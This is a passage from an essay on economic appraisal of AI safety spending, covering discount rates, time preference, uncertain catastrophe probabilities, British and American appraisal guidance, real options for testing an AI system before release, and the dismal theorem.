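| United States, 7% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| United States, 3% (regulations only) | 23 | 11 | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| United States, 2023 schedule (revoked) | 37 | 23 | 15 | 11 |
| Green Book until October 2026 | 20 | 9.4 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
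| 2026 British review | 25 | 14 | 7.8 | 4.5 |

### The dispute over pure time preference

Every British discount rate includes pure time preference, δ. At the official 0.5%, the wellbeing of someone living a century from now counts for 61% as much as ours. At 1.5% it would count for 23%, and at Stern's 0.1% for 90%.

The case for a positive δ starts from how people behave. Matthew Taylor of the York Health Economics Consortium observes that people generally want good experiences sooner and put off unpleasant ones. He thinks this is partly impatience and partly worry that circumstances will change before the benefit arrives. An appraisal should account for that risk in the expected benefits, so only the impatience supports a positive δ. Impatience is not universal, however, and his colleague Hayden Holmes says many people would accept slightly worse health now in return for better health later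 in life.

A person's impatience also differs from a government's discounting, because someone who spends money now instead of saving it gives up their own later consumption, while a government that discounts the wellbeing of people born in 2100 imposes the loss on others. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician behind the Ramsey rule, thought it indefensible to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones.

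A better argument for a positive δ is that people may care more about those close to them. Thomas Schelling compared distance in time with geographical and cultural distance in *Intergenerational discounting* (1995), and noted that people are often less willing to make sacrifices for distant strangers. This argument is awkward for anyone who defends both counting only citizens and a δ of zero, because counting only citizens already favours some people over others. One reply is that a state has the same duty to all its citizens, whenever they live. Another is that a yearly percentage is a poor measure of closeness, because it gives today's child less weight at 80 than at 20, although that person is no more distant from us at 80.

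In *A formula for success* (2020), the consultancy Oxera takes no position on whether governments should use the rate at which society ought to discount the future or the rate at which it actually does, describing this as more a question for moral philosophers than for economists. But HM Treasury has to put some number into the formula, and the 0.5% that Freeman and Groom kept is a defensible compromise rather than a measured value.

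For benefits in money, the choice matters less than the moral dispute might suggest, because most of the discount comes from growing wealth and risk. Taking 0.5 points off each of the review's rates raises the value of 100 due in a century from 7.8 to 12.7. The choice can matter far more for lives. If the monetary value of a life rises as fast as the usefulness of money falls, δ is the only discount left besides catastrophe risk. With a δ of 0.5% and no such risk, counting everyone born after the averted catastrophe makes the benefit 5.7 times as large, under the same assumptions as before. With a δ of zero and a continuing hazard of 0.1% a year, counting them makes it about 26 times as large. In an American appraisal, counting future citizens then raises the benefit about as much as counting foreigners does.

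Under the old guidance, analysts appraising very long-term projects tested their results with δ at zero as well as at 0.5%. Freeman and Groom would drop this and every other test that varies the discount rate. For projects that affect several generations, analysts would instead report undiscounted net benefits over time, so that ministers could discuss fairness separately.

Suppose a project costs £115 million now and brings benefits of £3 million a year for 125 years. The table uses the review's rates, with and without δ.

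| Years | Undiscounted benefits | Present value, δ at 0.5% | Present value, δ at zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–30 | £90m | £59m | £63m |
| 31–75 | £135m | £33m | £42m |
| 76–125 | £150m | £12m | £19m |
| Total | £375m | £104m | £124m |

The project fails with δ at 0.5% and passes with δ at zero. Under the proposal, ministers would see the failing result and the undiscounted benefits. They would learn that people living after year 75 receive 40% of the undiscounted benefits but account for only 12% of the present value. That still wouldn't tell them that the project passes if every generation's wellbeing gets equal weight. The undiscounted figures can't replace that test, because they also leave out the discounts for growing wealth and for risk, which still apply when δ is zero. A department could also report the result with δ at zero, with almost no extra work.

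## Testing the result when the probabilities are uncertain

For a loss ten years away, cutting the discount rate from 7% to 1.5% makes preventing it worth about 1.7 times as much. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than twenty, and guesses about the share of that risk that spending can remove differ by a factor of about ten. Testing only the discount rate therefore leaves out the most uncertain assumptions.

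### Estimates of the risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median superforecaster (a person who has predicted other events unusually well) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI specialist put it at 3%, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. Ord's 10% is higher partly because it covers a century and includes disasters that people survive.

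Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Researchers who were asked only about such outcomes resulting from a failure to control AI gave a median of 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023.

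Official assessments tend not to give a numerical probability. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel of experts wrote for some thirty governments, described views on losing control of AI that ranged from implausible to likely. The second edition, in February 2026, did not settle the disagreement.

### Evidence on what spending achieves

There is even less evidence on effectiveness. Neither Shulman and Thornley nor Jones based their figures on observing a programme at work, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because nobody can count the catastrophes a programme prevented. Researchers can measure smaller things, such as how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, but it takes several more steps to estimate how much that lowers the chance of catastrophe.

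Suppose a testing programme prevents a catastrophe only if it detects the dangerous system, the developer acts on the warning, the repair works, and nobody else releases a similar system. If each step has a 50% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the programme removes 6.25% of the risk. If each has a 10% chance, it removes 0.01%, so a fivefold difference in the estimate for each step changes the result by a factor of 625.

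The discount rate appears to matter much less than the uncertainty in the probabilities. If the AI risk over the next decade is 1%, a $10 billion American programme breaks even at a 7% discount rate when each step has about a 16% chance of success. At a 1.5% rate, each step needs about a 14% chance.

### How far the return moves

The next table combines the two uncertainties for the same $10 billion programme, again valuing 340 million lives at $10 million each and placing the catastrophe in year 10. It assumes that a tenth of the century's AI risk falls in the next decade, so the century estimates of 0.38% and 10% become 0.038% and 1%. In Jones's main case, $10 billion removes about 0.012% of the risk. Shulman and Thornley's package removes an average of about 0.135% per $10 billion, although most of that money goes on pandemics.

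| AI risk over the decade | Share of it removed | Return per dollar at 1.5% | Return per dollar at 7% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.135% | $4.00 | $2.30 |
| 1% | 0.012% | 35 cents | 21 cents |
| 0.038% | 0.135% | 15 cents | 9 cents |
| 0.038% | 0.012% | 1.3 cents | 0.8 cents |

The return in the top row is about 300 times the return in the bottom one. Each row either passes at both discount rates or fails at both.

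An analyst who cannot choose between the rows should average them rather than pick one from the middle. With equal weights, the average return is $1.12 at 1.5% and 66 cents at 7%, so whether the programme passes now depends on the discount rate. But almost 90% of that average comes from the top row. The programme would also pass at 7% if the weight on that row rose from 25% to 41% and the other rows shared the rest equally, and nobody has good evidence for either weight.

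### What the American rules ask for

OMB's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer on Circular A-4, lists discounting, unquantified effects and uncertainty as separate steps. In the 2003 circular, OMB asks agencies for ranges as well as central estimates. If an agency cannot value an important benefit, it can use break-even analysis to work out how large that benefit would have to be for the rule's total benefits to equal its costs. For rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more, OMB wants a formal uncertainty analysis, in which the agency gives each uncertain input a probability distribution and calculates the spread of results. Agencies may ask experts to supply the distributions.

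Fraas and Lutter count the treatment of uncertainty among the key changes OMB made in 2003. In the older A-94, which covers spending programmes, OMB sets no $1 billion threshold but does ask for tests of the main assumptions.

The reliability of a formal analysis depends on its probability distributions. Jones ran 10 million simulations, but running more would not have improved his guess about what safety spending achieves. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls such uncertainty a blind spot of cost-benefit analysis, which is suited to harms whose probabilities analysts can estimate with reasonable confidence. It describes OMB's guidance on other cases as vague, but acknowledges that decision scientists have not agreed on a replacement.

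### What the Green Book asks for

In the February 2026 Green Book, HM Treasury asks for a central estimate and a range, and defines the central estimate as the most likely value. This is misleading for AI safety spending, because the most likely benefit of almost any such programme is zero, as there will probably be no catastrophe for it to prevent. If the chance that the programme makes a difference is below 5%, both ends of a 90% confidence interval can also be zero.

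HM Treasury warns that such intervals often miss tail risks (rare outcomes with extreme costs), such as pandemics. It also allows expected values, but notes that the probabilities are often subjective. Of these measures, only an expected value would include the benefit of a typical AI safety programme.

Analysts must at least run sensitivity tests and calculate switching values for the preferred option. If they cannot price a benefit, they should use past evidence to explain whether its switching value is likely. There has been no AI catastrophe to provide such evidence, so a department might do better to break its switching value into steps, as with the 16% figure. Officials can form some view of whether a developer would act on a warning, but they can hardly judge whether a risk reduction of 5.8 in a million is likely.

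HM Treasury also says that a high-reward, high-risk option may be poor value if decision makers are particularly risk-averse. But a cautious minister has more reason to fund the safety programme, because it lowers the risk to the country. It looks risky as a project because it will probably achieve nothing.

Freeman and Groom oppose testing the discount rate, but they think testing other inputs during an appraisal is useful because it shows a department which estimates are worth more work. For AI safety, that would mean spending the appraisal budget on evidence about effectiveness.

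### When nobody can defend a probability

Freeman and Groom name catastrophic AI disruption as a possible case of Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can list all the outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. Expected values, and therefore present values, do not exist in that case, so no discount rate can help.

One alternative is to minimise the greatest possible regret. Suppose a £1 billion programme might prevent a loss of £20 trillion. A government would regret £1 billion if it funded the programme and didn't need it, and almost £20 trillion if it refused and did need it, so the rule is to fund it. But the answer would be the same if the chance of needing the programme were one in a trillion. The rule would also justify any number of other precautions against imaginable disasters.

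Freeman and Groom call such methods complex and largely untested, and would allow the Knightian argument only in very limited cases. They think people often use it when probabilities are hard, but not impossible, to estimate. That seems right for much AI safety spending, since even a wide range of probabilities is enough to answer some questions. An American programme that removed a hundredth of the AI risk for $1 billion would pass at a 7% discount rate even if the risk over the decade were only 0.038%.

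### Paying to keep a choice open

A small example shows how the real options methods that Freeman and Groom prefer for extinction and lock-in can change a decision.

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow the release of a powerful AI system. If the system is safe, it brings benefits of £100 billion. If it is dangerous, it causes a permanent loss of £20 trillion. The chance of danger is 0.4%, so releasing it now has an expected value of

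0.996 × £100 billion − 0.004 × £20,000 billion = £19.6 billion

A simple appraisal would approve the release. Suppose, though, that a year of testing would reveal whether the system was dangerous, and the government would then release it only if it was safe. Waiting for the results would be worth 0.996 × £100 billion / 1.03, or £96.7 billion today at a 3% discount rate. That is £77.1 billion more than releasing the system immediately, so the government should pay up to £77.1 billion for the tests.

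The table shows how this changes with the chance of danger and the quality of the tests.

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Tests catch every dangerous system | Tests catch half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4% | £77.1 billion | £38.3 billion |
| 0.04% | £5.1 billion | £1.2 billion |
| 0.004% | −£2.1 billion | −£2.5 billion |

The discount rate has little effect in the top row, where perfect tests are worth £78.5 billion at 1.5% and £73.5 billion at 7%. It matters more in the middle row, where their value falls from £6.5 billion to £1.5 billion, because the cost of delay is a larger share of the gain. In the bottom row, a year's delay costs more than the information is worth.

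The example leaves out false alarms, which would block some safe systems. It also assumes that waiting keeps the choice open. If a developer abroad releases a similar system in the meantime, the government loses a year of benefits and may suffer the catastrophe anyway.

HM Treasury includes real options in its guidance but warns that they usually require probabilities, which can introduce "spurious accuracy". Freeman and Groom reply that an accurate present value needs probabilities just as much. They are right, so the warning is no reason to prefer ordinary discounting to real options. Freeman and Groom leave open whether real options are practical for British departments, though they understand that the Dutch government has used them successfully for Rotterdam harbour.

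### Life values when everyone is at risk

The evidence behind official life values mostly concerns individual risks of around 1 in 10,000. Using it for a threat to a whole population raises two problems.

One is that people cannot keep paying in proportion as the risk grows. Take someone who consumes $56,000 a year for forty years, or $2.24 million in all, and values small risks at $10 million a life. With μ at 2 and the payment spread evenly over those years, the most they would pay to remove a risk p, as a share of lifetime consumption, is

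4.46p / (1 + 4.46p)

where 4.46 is $10 million divided by $2.24 million.

| Risk removed | Most they would pay | Implied value of a life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $10.0 million |
| 1% | $96,000 | $9.6 million |
| 10% | $691,000 | $6.9 million |
| 50% | $1.55 million | $3.1 million |

This matters little for the programmes in the worked appraisal, which break even if they cut each person's risk by a few in a million, but it would matter a great deal for a programme said to remove a 10% risk.

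The other problem is that the deaths would all happen together. Cutting every American's risk of death by one in a million saves 340 lives on average, whether the danger is scattered accidents or a single event that kills the whole country. The usual value per life is the same in both cases. But that value is based on what people will pay for their own safety, and when someone dies in an accident, their family, workplace and country survive. Extinction would destroy those too, so the usual value probably understates the loss. No standard official figure corrects for this, and an analyst who adds an allowance should show it separately.

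### Why large catastrophes cannot be appraised one at a time

Ordinary appraisal assumes that projects are small and that their values can be added together. Freeman and Groom test these assumptions with a benefit due in ten years, when each person is expected to consume about £30,500. If μ is 2, a benefit of £10,000 per person is worth only about 6,300 times as much as a benefit of £1.

Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to disasters in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015). Let w be the largest share of consumption that people would give up permanently to remove one threat. For each threat, they define

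B = (1 − w)^(1 − μ) − 1

and show that the Bs can be added together, although the ws cannot. With μ at 2, B is w / (1 − w).

Suppose a country faces three independent threats and would give up 20% of its consumption (w) to remove any one alone. Removing each threat has a B of 0.25, so removing all three has a B of 0.75. This corresponds to a w of 43%, not the 60% reached by adding the three separate figures. Now suppose that removing each threat costs 15% of the remaining consumption.

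| Threat removed | Most people would pay, as a share of remaining consumption | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 20% | 15% |
| Second | 16.7% | 15% |
| Third | 14.3% | 15% |

Each project passes when an analyst appraises it alone, but the country should remove only two of the three threats. Removing one threat makes people in the future better off, so protecting their consumption further does less good and people will pay less for each successive removal. The result is sensitive to μ, and at Freeman and Groom's value of 1.25, removing all three threats would be worthwhile.

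A $10 billion programme costs the United States about 0.03% of a year's income, so it would not crowd out protection against pandemics or nuclear war. The argument matters more at the scale Jones considers, where society might spend several percent of its income every year on AI safety alone. A government thinking of spending that much should appraise its plans for the main threats together.

### The dismal theorem

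Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) describes a more drastic way cost-benefit analysis can fail. Its "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which the expected value of protecting future consumption is infinite.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that consumption halves, a 0.5% chance that it falls to a quarter, a 0.25% chance that it falls to an eighth, and so on without end. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does 2.4 times as much good after the first disaster, 5.7 times after the second and 13.5 times after the third. Multiplying each figure by its probability gives 0.024, 0.028 and 0.034. Each term is 19% larger than the one before, so the total grows without limit. If each further halving were only a third as likely as the last, the terms would shrink and the total would be finite.

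Weitzman argued that we have too little experience of extreme events to rule out the first pattern, which statisticians call a fat tail. We have even less experience with AI, so his argument might seem to justify unlimited spending on AI safety.

Critics of Weitzman's theorem mostly object to what it assumes about consumption near zero. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus argued that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Pindyck made a related point the same year in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*. If there is a limit on how much good an extra pound can do, the value of protection is finite, and a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

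The critics are right that a budget should not be based on the infinite result. In the example, the total is 0.17 if the analyst stops after five halvings, when people have a thirty-second of today's consumption. It rises to 3.9 after twenty halvings, but nobody could live on a millionth of today's consumption. Weitzman accepted that some limit was necessary, and his point that the answer depends heavily on where the analyst sets it still holds. In the American appraisal, the limit comes from valuing 340 million lives at $10 million each, so the result is finite however fat the tail is.

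### Government appraisals of AI safety measures

No well-known British or American government appraisal puts a money value on preventing an AI catastrophe, although one may exist among the many impact assessments that few people read. The closest examples are the academic appraisals by Shulman and Thornley and by Jones.

A department could publish such an appraisal without settling on a probability of catastrophe. It could report the break-even risk reduction, explain each step by which the programme might achieve it, and say which steps have supporting evidence.
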